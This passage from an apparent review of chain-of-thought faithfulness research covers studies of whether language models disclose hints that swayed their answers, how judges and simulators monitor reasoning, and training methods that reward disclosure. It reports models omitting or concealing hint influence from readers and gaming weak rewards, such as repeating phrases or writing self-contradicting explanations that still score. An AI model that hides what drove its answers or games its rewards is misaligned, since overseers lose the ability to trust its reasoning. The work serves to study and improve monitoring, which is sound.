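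Chen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the outcome, would fix this. Disclosure improved modestly and then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a text hint had changed the answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought had relied on the hint openly. The average disclosure rate was 69.7%. A model's size hardly predicted its rate, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

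| What the hint claimed | Share of influences disclosed |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contained this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than those that involved social pressure. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the hint about unauthorized access also told the model to use the information. Young's hints were generally more explicit than Chen and colleagues', which probably helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints more often in his study (74.8%) than in theirs (39%). Differences in the model version and the judge may also have contributed. Disclosure may also depend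 on whether the hint is misleading. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

In Young's keyword search, the gap between the reasoning and the answer shown to the user varied widely from model to model. On average, the keywords appeared in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers:

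| Model | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and "systematically suppress" it in their answers, but the experiment does not establish this. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for an explanation, so answering only "C" would count as an omission. A fairer test of suppression would ask the model why it chose C. The gap still matters because a company that shows users only the final answer hides most of the disclosures.

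These studies report only the top row of the four-outcome table, so they don't show how often a model mentions hints that had no effect. Researchers can't calculate phi without that figure, and a model that mentioned every hint would disclose 100% of influences. Anyone repeating these tests should record mentions for every prompt with a hint, which requires no extra model runs. The tests also need written reasoning to examine. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

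### What counts as a mention

For an inserted word such as "grayish", a program can search the explanation for the word. This search will miss synonyms, although Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 examples by hand and found no paraphrases. Hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, are harder to check because a chain of thought may cite the suggestion as a reason, mention it in passing or reject it.

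Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 cases to three judges and found that the measured disclosure rate depended on the judge. A set of 38 search patterns found a disclosure in 74.4% of the cases. When a panel of three language models reviewed the cases that the patterns had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found disclosure in 69.7%.

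The disagreement was largest for the professor hint, where the patterns and panel found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the patterns and panel found a disclosure, and in two cases only Claude did. Almost every chain of thought cited the professor, so the disagreement was mainly about whether the model admitted to relying on the professor. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models when the patterns and panel judged disclosure, but seventh when Claude did. Young did not have people label a sample, so the study cannot show which judge was most accurate.

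Keyword searches can produce both false negatives and false positives. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* warns that they miss paraphrases such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". But its list for metadata hints also includes the word "source", which could easily appear in a chain of thought for other reasons.

Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 explanations by hand to check their judge, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These percentages imply that 16 of the explanations disclosed the hint, and that the judge found five of them and wrongly flagged nine of the other 84. A judge that always answered "not disclosed" would have agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. GPT-4o, a larger model, reached 87% agreement with only one false flag, but the figures imply that it found just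 four of the 16 disclosures. When disclosures are rare, agreement alone is a poor measure of a judge, so testers should report precision and recall.

Those judges at least knew which hint to look for. Judging whether an explanation is complete is harder without such a clue, as Mittal and Arike (2026) found in *C2-Faith*. They took 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems, deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle, and asked three language models to rate from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning remained. With 70% of these steps missing, the models' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference rating of 2.2. Their ratings also correlated only weakly with the reference ratings, at most 0.33.

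The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which had access to the deleted steps but was also one of the three judges, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. But as the deletions grew from 10% to 70%, all three judges' average ratings fell by less than the reference rating, which fell from 3.5 to 2.2. DeepSeek-V3.1's, for example, fell from 3.9 to 3.3. An undisclosed hint should be harder to notice than a missing step in a proof, because the argument for the hinted answer can read smoothly without mentioning the hint.

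### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often fail to mention hints. In their tests of three small models, roughly 80% or more of the explanations for hint-influenced answers left the hint out. They offer three kinds of evidence that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

First, the researchers replaced the chains of thought that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings, the model then changed its answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting it did so 60% of the time. In those cases, the written reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

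The second kind of evidence is a mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the written reasoning. Both effects are changes in the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = probability with the hint and the original reasoning − probability with no hint and the original reasoning

indirect effect = probability with no hint and the reasoning written under the hint − probability with no hint and the original reasoning

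Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving the hint out but supplying the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. With an answer hidden in metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which is closer to what we would expect if the model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it already had.

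This is good evidence that the reasoning contributes to the answer, but the reasoning is still not a reliable guide to the hint's influence. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which let it argue for the hinted answer. That argument may well have contributed to the answer, but a reader would take it for the model's own view of the question, even though the model had argued differently without the hint.

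The third kind of evidence is a new measure, faithful@k, which is the probability that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. For each question, the researchers sampled 128 responses and kept the *n* that gave the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, then:

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *n* − *c* explanations without a mention) ÷ (ways to choose *k* of all *n*)

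A model's score is the average over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, the small models' scores barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor hint often shapes the reasoning even when a particular explanation omits it.

An overseer normally reads only one explanation, so faithful@1 is the relevant number for them. Suppose 40 responses give the hinted answer and four of them mention the hint. Faithful@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses drawn from the 40 mentions the hint, is 0.88, but an overseer who reads one explanation has a 10% chance of learning about the hint.

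Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that their measure amounts to cherry-picking. They answer that the score rises steadily with *k* and that different hints produce differently shaped curves, which they would not expect if models were faithful only by chance. Neither point is convincing. The formula guarantees that the score never falls as *k* grows, and chance alone can produce differently shaped curves. If each explanation independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the score at *k* = 16 is 0.81; if the chance is 0.1%, the score is 0.02. The mediation analysis supports their view much better.

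The judge's errors are another problem for faithful@k. It wrongly flagged 11% of the explanations that did not disclose the hint as disclosing it. If such errors were independent, about 84% of questions would have at least one false flag among sixteen explanations. False flags can't be this common for every hint, because the curves for the other hints are flat, but false flags could account for part of the rise with the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava consider false flags less of a concern because their analysis focuses on explanations that the judge marked as not disclosing the hint. That is true of the first two kinds of evidence but not of faithful@k.

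Faithful@k could still be useful for auditing. If an auditor samples the same prompt many times and one response mentions a hint, the auditor has reason to test whether the hint also affected the other responses, by removing it and running the model again. This takes more work than reading a single explanation, but it can reveal influences the auditor had not thought to look for.

Whether an omission counts as unfaithful matters less to such an auditor than to someone designing a training method. Zaman and Srivastava recommend training models with more general objectives that lead them to reveal the real-world factors behind their answers, rather than training them to mention artificial hints. They note that an earlier method, which trained models to admit when they exploit flaws in a reward, was tested on cases very similar to its training data. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation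 Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning cues that influenced its answer and omitting those that did not. This at least discourages needless mentions, but the developer still chooses the cues. Another test is whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's behaviour, which does not require the explanation to name any particular cue.

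## Rewarding explanations that mention what changed the answer

A developer can turn the four outcomes of a cue test into a reward. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues do this for two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions a cue that changed the answer or omits a cue that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write example explanations, because comparing the model's answers with and without the cue shows whether the explanation should mention it.

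The researchers used two kinds of cue. One is a random word, as in "the bike is robustly tied to a sign". The other is someone's opinion, such as "My colleague said the answer is C", which always favours a wrong answer. The procedure has six steps:

1. Insert a cue into a question. For random words, a program finds places where a word of the right type would be grammatical, and a language model picks the most natural-sounding of several candidates.
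2. Run the model with and without the cue, always taking its most probable answer, and record whether the answer changed.
3. Repeat until there are enough influential cues, then drop cases from the larger group until half the cues are influential.
4. Show the model the question with the cue and the answer it gave, and sample 16 explanations of that answer.
5. Search each explanation for the inserted word, or for the person whose opinion it was, and assign the reward.
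6. Update the model to make the better explanations more likely.

The questions came from e-SNLI and Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations. Training on up to 6,000 of them took about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The update in the last step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each explanation with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

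If four of the 16 explanations receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the four then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other twelve has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the four more likely and the other twelve less likely. *FaithLens* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model that detects and explains hallucinations, also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

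If all 16 explanations earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often with cues that the model rarely mentions. If it mentions the colleague in 1% of its explanations, only 15% of groups will contain a mention to reinforce, compared with 81% if it mentions the colleague in 10% of them.

Cheah and colleagues apply the update only to the explanation. If they also applied it to the answer, the model could get more reward by changing its answers to suit its explanations.

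### Why half the cues must be influential

In the invented table of 1,000 cue tests, the explanations disclosed 300 influential cues and correctly omitted 400 that had no influence, so their average reward is 0.70. A model that never mentions a cue is right only in the 500 cases without influence, so it averages 0.50. A model that mentions every cue also averages 0.50, as does one that mentions cues at random.

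This only works because the two groups are equally large. In general:

average reward = share influential × share of those mentioned + share not influential × share of those omitted

If only 20 of the 1,000 cues were influential, the same model would mention 12 of them and omit 784 of the other 980, for an average reward of 0.80. If it mentioned no cues, it would average 0.98. To beat that, it would have to mention influential cues at more than 49 times the rate of the others. If the two groups were the same size, it would only have to mention influential cues more often than the others.

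*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in supervised training, where models were trained to predict how their own answers would change if a cue were removed. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request will refuse with or without the cue, so nearly every training label is "would not change", and the model just learns to repeat that label.

Balancing has a drawback if influential cues are rare, as they may be once the model is in use. Suppose a trained model mentions 77% of influential words and 23% of the others. These rates roughly match the best random-word result below, assuming the model errs equally often in both groups. With 20 influential words in 1,000, it would make about 15 useful mentions and 225 needless ones. A developer who needs mentions to be reliable should therefore also test the model on cues in their natural proportions.

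### Results by type of cue

The table gives phi, the correlation between influence and mention, before and after training. The "new questions" come from the two training datasets. The models did not train on the "new datasets", which are ComVE and StrategyQA. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts to answer.

| Cue | Model | New questions, before | New questions, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
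|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The gains are large on new questions of a familiar kind. With balanced groups, a phi of 0.664 means that influence and mention agreed in at most 83% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. On new datasets, the results for random words are close to zero. Only the opinion results carry over, and they do so much better for Qwen than for Llama. Cheah and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the test cases, so the intervals don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. That variation might partly explain the gap between the two models.

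Training on one type of cue did little for the other, so there is only weak evidence that the models learned a general rule. In the results table, Llama's score rose only from 0.038 to 0.057 when it trained on random words and was tested on opinions. Qwen's rose from 0.058 to 0.069 on new questions, and from 0.048 to 0.138 on new datasets. When Llama trained on opinions and was tested on random words, its score rose from 0.048 to 0.178. The paper's text reports the 0.178 for the opposite direction, and treats it as a hint that Llama had learned a general rule, because a model that had only learned to mention odd adverbs would have no reason to mention a teacher's opinion.

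### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the cue had changed their answer. According to the appendix, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions and from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words. The main text instead gives 0.607 for Qwen and 0.664 for Llama on opinions, but these are the reinforcement learning scores from the table above. Llama's supervised results in the appendix are unreliable because the figures for training and test questions are identical and the rows for the two cues seem to be swapped.

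So Qwen learned to detect influences on familiar kinds of question, but on the new datasets it scored only 0.132 for opinions and 0.115 for random words. Cheah and colleagues report, without giving scores, that the supervised models still failed to disclose these influences when asked for an explanation and often gave a generic one, such as that the word had not affected the decision.

The comparison does not show that only reinforcement learning can teach disclosure, because the supervised models practised one-word replies while the others practised explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes supervised training on explanations. The researchers find the word that most influenced a classification, then train the model to name it or to repeat the text with that word blacked out. These explanations became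 more faithful, and the improvement appeared to carry over to new tasks and to explanations that name several words, even though each training example was built around a single word.

### Labels that go out of date

The influence labels come from the model as it was before training. During training, a colleague's opinion that used to change the model's answer may stop doing so, but the reward still favours explanations that mention the colleague. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how much the answers changed during training.

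It is also unclear what the test scores mean, because the paper describes them in two ways. One passage says the researchers compared the explanations with the trained model's current answers, in which case part of the gain could come from answers that had drifted towards the old labels. Another says they used the original model's answers, in which case the scores show whether the explanations disclose what influenced the original model rather than the trained one. The printed examples fit the second description, since every one has the same answer before and after training. If one label in ten were out of date, with these errors spread evenly, a phi of 0.664 against the old labels would be about 0.53 against the current ones.

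Guo and colleagues tested directly what old labels do. They trained Qwen3 8B to complete sentences such as "The response would change to B", using labels from the original model, and added a term that holds its ordinary answers in place:

loss = error in predicting the labels + λ × divergence from the original model's answers

The answers still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories and 63% for refusals. The model had therefore learned to describe its current behaviour, even though the training labels came from its old behaviour. Without the extra term, the answers drifted further, and the predictions fitted the original model better than the trained one.

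In another experiment on the hint questions, the researchers relabelled the data at every step so that a chosen share of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. The model predicted its current behaviour well when at least 70% of the labels matched, but poorly at 60% or below. Training Qwen on labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's original labels on only 53% of examples, also led Qwen to describe itself better than it described either original model. However, its accuracy was lower with Llama's labels (69%) than with its own (88%). The researchers' explanation is incomplete, since some results from varying the learning rate contradict it.

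These findings suggest that the agreement reward can still work with old labels if the model's answers stay close to the originals. Updating only the explanations may help keep the answers close but doesn't guarantee it, because the same parameters produce both. Guo and colleagues also used supervised training on short predictions rather than GRPO on free explanations. A developer can avoid relying on the analogy with their work by rerunning the trained model with and without each cue and recomputing phi from the new answers.

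### What the reward counts as disclosure

Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, which misses synonyms and paraphrases. One example asks whether "A model is smilingly doing a shoot" follows from another sentence. The untrained Qwen wrote that the statement "introduces the idea of smiling" and received no reward. After training on opinions, it made nearly the same argument but used "smilingly", and received a reward of 1. Some of the gain for random words could therefore come from learning to repeat the exact word.

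The search can reward explanations that mention an opinion without admitting its influence. Qwen decided that a man riding a bicycle was not fixing it, then switched to "Maybe" when a colleague favoured that answer. After training, it argued that the text gave no information about repairs and ended by saying "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the full reward. The paper's other two examples of rewarded opinion mentions take the same form. All three tell the reader about the opinion but suggest that the model checked it independently, when in fact the opinion changed the answer. Young found a similar difference between search patterns and a judge that looked for actual reliance on a professor's hint. A stricter judge could considerably lower the opinion scores, which are the paper's best results.

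The reward also doesn't depend on the rest of the explanation. Llama answered that a character named Remy would want to make sure his directions were accurate. After training on random words, it explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer, but it received a reward of 1 because it contains the influential word "tutorially".

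The researchers looked for two ways a model could game the reward. It could copy large parts of the question to be sure of including the cue, but they found no significant rise in the overlap between questions and explanations that correctly mentioned a cue. It could also shorten its explanations to avoid needless mentions, and explanations did get shorter, especially those that didn't mention the cue. Shorter explanations aren't necessarily worse, but the test covers only one inserted cue per question. A model could stop mentioning everything else that influenced it without losing any reward, so phi could rise while the explanations became less complete. To check for this, a developer could insert two cues and apply the reward to only one of them during training.

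Both models have about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not measure how training affected their accuracy. Larger models might gain less from the training if they already disclose more. Or they might be better at finding a rule that earns the reward without any insight into their own reasons, such as naming the colleague whenever their answer matches the colleague's. The results do not favour either possibility.

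### Rewards for persuasion and for following the reasoning

Some earlier methods sound similar but reward something else. MARIO, from Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, trains a small model to write an explanation followed by an answer. Its consistency reward uses two judge models, one of which sees the explanation:

consistency = probability of the correct answer given the question and explanation − probability of the correct answer given the question alone

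The formula rewards an explanation for raising a judge's probability of the correct answer, not of the answer the model gave. Suppose B is correct, but a professor's hint has led the model to choose C. From the question alone, the judge gives B a probability of 0.40. If an argument for B raises this to 0.70, the argument earns a reward of 0.30, even though the model chose C. If the admission "I chose C because the professor did" lowers it to 0.25, the admission earns −0.15. The reward therefore discourages disclosure when a hint has misled the model, which is when a reader most needs it.

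MARIO also rewards plausibility, varied wording and correct answers. It sorts the model's outputs by score, labels them with special tokens, and later prompts the model with the best labels to get similar outputs. People preferred its explanations to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset. Ramnath and colleagues did not try to reward completeness because they knew of no reliable automatic measure of it.

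Their experiments also show how a model can exploit a weak reward. When they rewarded factual accuracy, as judged by another language model, the model answered a question about whether snow leopards can swim by writing "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. When they added a reward for varied wording, the model stopped repeating itself but left its explanations unfinished. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia without mentioning Venus.

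FRODO, from Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, tries to make the answer follow the written reasoning. One model learns to write the reasoning by preference optimization, from pairs in which a larger model has written one correct and one misleading or irrelevant argument. A second model reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. Its training combines three losses:

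- The first trains it to give the correct answer after correct reasoning.
- The second trains it to give a different answer after reasoning that supports that answer.
- The third widens the gap between its score for the correct answer after correct reasoning and its score for the same answer after misleading reasoning. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would narrow the gap.)

Paul and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when they replaced correct reasoning with misleading reasoning written by GPT-4. A larger fall means the answer depends more on the reasoning. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell 39.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with their method, compared with 32.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning. On QuaRel, a set of questions about physical quantities, it fell 31.2 points, compared with 29.2. The second loss contributed most of the improvement.

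None of these losses encourages the first model to mention a hint. If a professor's opinion leads it to write a one-sided case for C, and the second model answers C because of that case, FRODO has worked as intended, but the reader still doesn't learn that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

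## Training explanations that let another model predict behaviour

Cheah and colleagues' reward depends on finding a particular word in an explanation. In a more flexible test, a second model, called a simulator, reads the explanation and predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the input. An explanation that leads to correct predictions has high counterfactual simulatability. This test allows paraphrases, and an explanation gets no credit for mentioning a professor if it implies that the professor made no difference to the answer.

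The test can also catch the omission in the film review. Suppose the classifier could generate explanations, and its explanation was that the review is positive because it calls the acting superb. A simulator would wrongly predict from this that deleting "superb" changes the label, so the explanation would fail. The explanation "either 'superb' or 'great' is enough" would pass.

### From repeating an answer to predicting a new one

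Early tests asked the simulator to predict the very answer that the explanation was about. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that a simulator can do this without learning anything from the explanation. It may guess the answer from the input alone, or the explanation may give the answer away. By their estimate, explanations written by people give it away about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. They therefore measure an effect:

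effect = correct with input and explanation − correct with input alone

Each term is 1 if the simulator predicts the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The adjusted score is the mean of two averages, one of the effect over explanations that give the answer away and one of the effect over explanations that don't. With one model's explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the answers on SNLI, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't give the answer away tended to mislead the simulator. Human explanations scored 4.3 points.

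Hase and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on this idea:

reward = α × probability of the answer given input and explanation − (1 − α) × probability of the answer given the explanation alone

Both probabilities come from the simulator, and the second term discourages explanations that just state the answer. The results were weak. With an approximate gradient, only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, and reinforcement learning was unstable.

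Changing the input mostly solves the problem of leaked answers, since the answer to the old question does not determine the answer to the new one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation, then asked people which answer the explanation implied. They dropped the questions where the explanation implied no answer, and defined precision as the share of the remaining questions where the model gave the implied answer.

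On yes/no questions from StrategyQA, GPT-4's precision was 81.1% for chains of thought and 83.9% for explanations written after the answer. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, then denied that pork belly is hard to find there. Precision barely correlated (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training on human approval would probably not improve it. Chen and colleagues suggested instead rewarding the model when the simulator correctly predicts its answers.

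Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a simulator might have guessed just as well without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the simulator predict once without the explanation and once with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does the same with human users as well as language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the room for improvement:

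normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain was between 11% and 37% for the 18 models in that study, none of which had been specially trained for this. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five simulators to the wrong prediction, so training still has much to improve.

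### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use the simulator's success to train chains of thought. Their method has five steps:

1. Make pairs of questions. In the cue setting, the original question contains a cue, such as a fabricated answer key or a professor's opinion, and the counterfactual input is the same question without it. In the general setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. The researchers keep only related questions that the model and the simulator answer differently, so the simulator can't succeed by answering the question itself.
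2. Run the model on both questions. It writes one chain of thought for each question with a cue, or 16 for each original question in the general setting.
3. Give the simulator the original question, the chain of thought, the answer and the counterfactual question, and ask what the model will answer. A second prediction, made without the chain of thought, serves as a baseline.
4. If no chain of thought led to a correct prediction, ask an untrained copy of the model to rewrite one. The copy makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. Successful chains of thought become positive examples and failed ones become negative examples.
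5. Train on both kinds of example, then return to step 2, for up to six rounds.

Comparing the two predictions in step 3 shows what the chain of thought added. In the professor example, a simulator that sees only the answer C will probably predict C without the hint too. If the chain of thought attributes the answer to the professor's hint, the simulator can correct its prediction to B. If a hint had no effect but the chain of thought attributes the answer to it, the simulator may abandon a correct prediction.

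If the cue changed the answer, the rewriting prompt for cues requires the new text to argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, say that the cue changed the model's mind, and end with the answer it originally gave with the cue. If the cue had no effect, the text must say so. Cheah and colleagues' word search would count that denial as a needless mention, but here it helps the simulator.

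The loss for a pair of examples is:

loss = −R × log p(good) − λ × R × log(1 − p(bad) + ε)

Here p(good) is the probability the model gives to the successful chain of thought and its answer, and p(bad) is the same for the failed one. The first term makes the good text more likely, and the second makes the bad text less likely. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. They set the weight R to 5 when the chain of thought corrected or misled the simulator.

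This weight also affects how often the model follows cues. The simulator that sees only the answer rarely predicts that a cue mattered, so a chain of thought can correct its prediction mostly in cases where the cue did change the answer. Giving these cases more weight trains the model to disclose the influence, but also to give the influenced answer. Weights above 5 can make the model follow cues more often, and lower weights can make it follow them less. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate roughly constant in large models, which makes it easier to compare them before and after training. A developer who wants a less suggestible model might prefer a lower weight.

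It is less clear how much the negative examples matter. Any given hundred-word text has a probability close to zero, so the second term, as printed, would hardly affect training unless the code applies it token by token. Hase and Potts saw little difference between values of λ from 0.1 to 1. Their full method beat training on successful examples alone, but that comparison removed both the weighting and the negative examples.

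The method avoids one weakness of Cheah and colleagues' training, which relied on influence labels from the original model. Step 2 runs again in every round, so the labels follow changes in the model's behaviour. The training data also include some of the model's own answers to the counterfactual questions, which helps keep those answers stable.

### Results with cues

Hase and Potts treat the cue setting as a monitoring problem, in which the simulator has to detect from the chain of thought whether the cue changed the answer. Recall is the share of influential cues that it detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of other cues that it wrongly takes to be influential. The main score is their geometric mean, or G-mean:

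G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

For gpt-oss-120b on SNLI, training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. If the false-alarm rate is 3% both before and after training, the G-mean rises from √(0.12 × 0.97) ≈ 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) ≈ 0.92. That 58-point gain is larger than the 31 to 48 points the paper reports across its four main datasets, so the recall figures may come from a particular run or a different way of averaging.

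If only 20 of 1,000 cues were influential, these rates would produce about 17 correct detections and at most 29 false alarms. Cheah and colleagues' random-word results imply far more needless mentions. However, a model can notice a fabricated answer key more easily than a stray adverb.

The simulator that was given only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the chains of thought. The improvement also carried over to new questions and datasets. The table shows the G-mean for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model trained only on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

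| Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.510 | 0.791 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.547 | 0.898 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 0.358 | 0.636 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.247 | 0.718 |

Accuracy on the tasks usually changed by no more than two points. Prompting helped much less than training. When the researchers described the test to Qwen3-235B and told it that a simulator would read its reasoning, the G-mean rose by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 after training. Training also gained 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method that teaches models to state when they follow a cue.

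Larger models were not easier to monitor before training. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both had a G-mean of 35% on cues held out of training. After training, Qwen3-4B reached 61% and Qwen3-235B reached 70%.

In one example, Qwen3-235B received a legal question with a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer was B. Before training, it argued for B and suggested that the professor's view reflected the same reasoning. After training, it argued for A, then wrote "I will defer to his judgment and change my answer". This explanation is much more useful to a reader. But the model's written reasoning for B has also changed, and it now closely follows the rewriting prompt. The training may have taught the model to report a reliance on the professor that it already had, or to defer to professors in a new and explicit way. The answers alone are not enough to tell which.

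The simulator also has an advantage over a real overseer, because it sees the question both with and without the cue and is instructed to look for the difference first. An overseer who reads only the original question has to notice the cue unaided.

### General counterfactuals

The gains in the general setting were much smaller. For gpt-oss-120b, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and part of this came from changes in the model's answers. On SNLI and on questions about whether a person's reasons are fair, the advantage of seeing the chain of thought grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points, respectively. On everyday moral judgments and legal questions, the simulator that saw only the answers improved too, because the model's answers had become easier to predict without its explanations becoming more informative. On MMLU, both simulators got slightly worse.

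In one SNLI example, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model has to decide whether it follows that he is hiking. The model answered no and explained that he might be on a street. The counterfactual question placed him on a mountain trail, so the simulator expected a yes. The model still answered no, which showed that the reason it had given was not decisive. After training, the model explained instead that the man could just be standing there, and the simulator predicted its answer correctly.

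In another example, a parent stops taking a son camping because he can swim, and the model calls this unjustified. After training, the model's explanation added that being unable to swim would not rule out camping either. This let the simulator predict the model's answer to a counterfactual question about a boy who can't swim. But the boy in the original question can swim, so the added point may have played no part in the original answer. Simulatability rewards any true information about how the model treats similar inputs, whether or not it describes what produced the original answer.

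The model also needs some idea of what might change in the counterfactual question. Hase and Potts tested this by putting the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original one, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss. If it wrote about an answer key and the counterfactual question contained a professor's opinion, the explanation did not help the simulator. Hase and Potts suggest this may also explain the small gains in the general setting, where the changes are hard to anticipate.

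The choice of counterfactuals determines which omissions the training can correct. If the paired questions differ only in a professor's opinion, a model can leave its preference for the first option out of its explanation without losing any reward. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* recommends using real cases that differ in up to two features. Random insertions can produce unnatural inputs, changing one feature at a time can miss how features combine, and questions too different from the original can test the model's general knowledge more than its stated reasons. Hase and Potts's language-model questions partly share this last problem, since a question about different entities may depend on facts that the explanation had no reason to mention.

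### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

Training can make a model easier to predict by changing its explanations to fit its behaviour, or its behaviour to fit its explanations. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train for each kind of change separately. In their main example, Llama 3.1 8B says it will not produce content that invokes discrimination, but then complies with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

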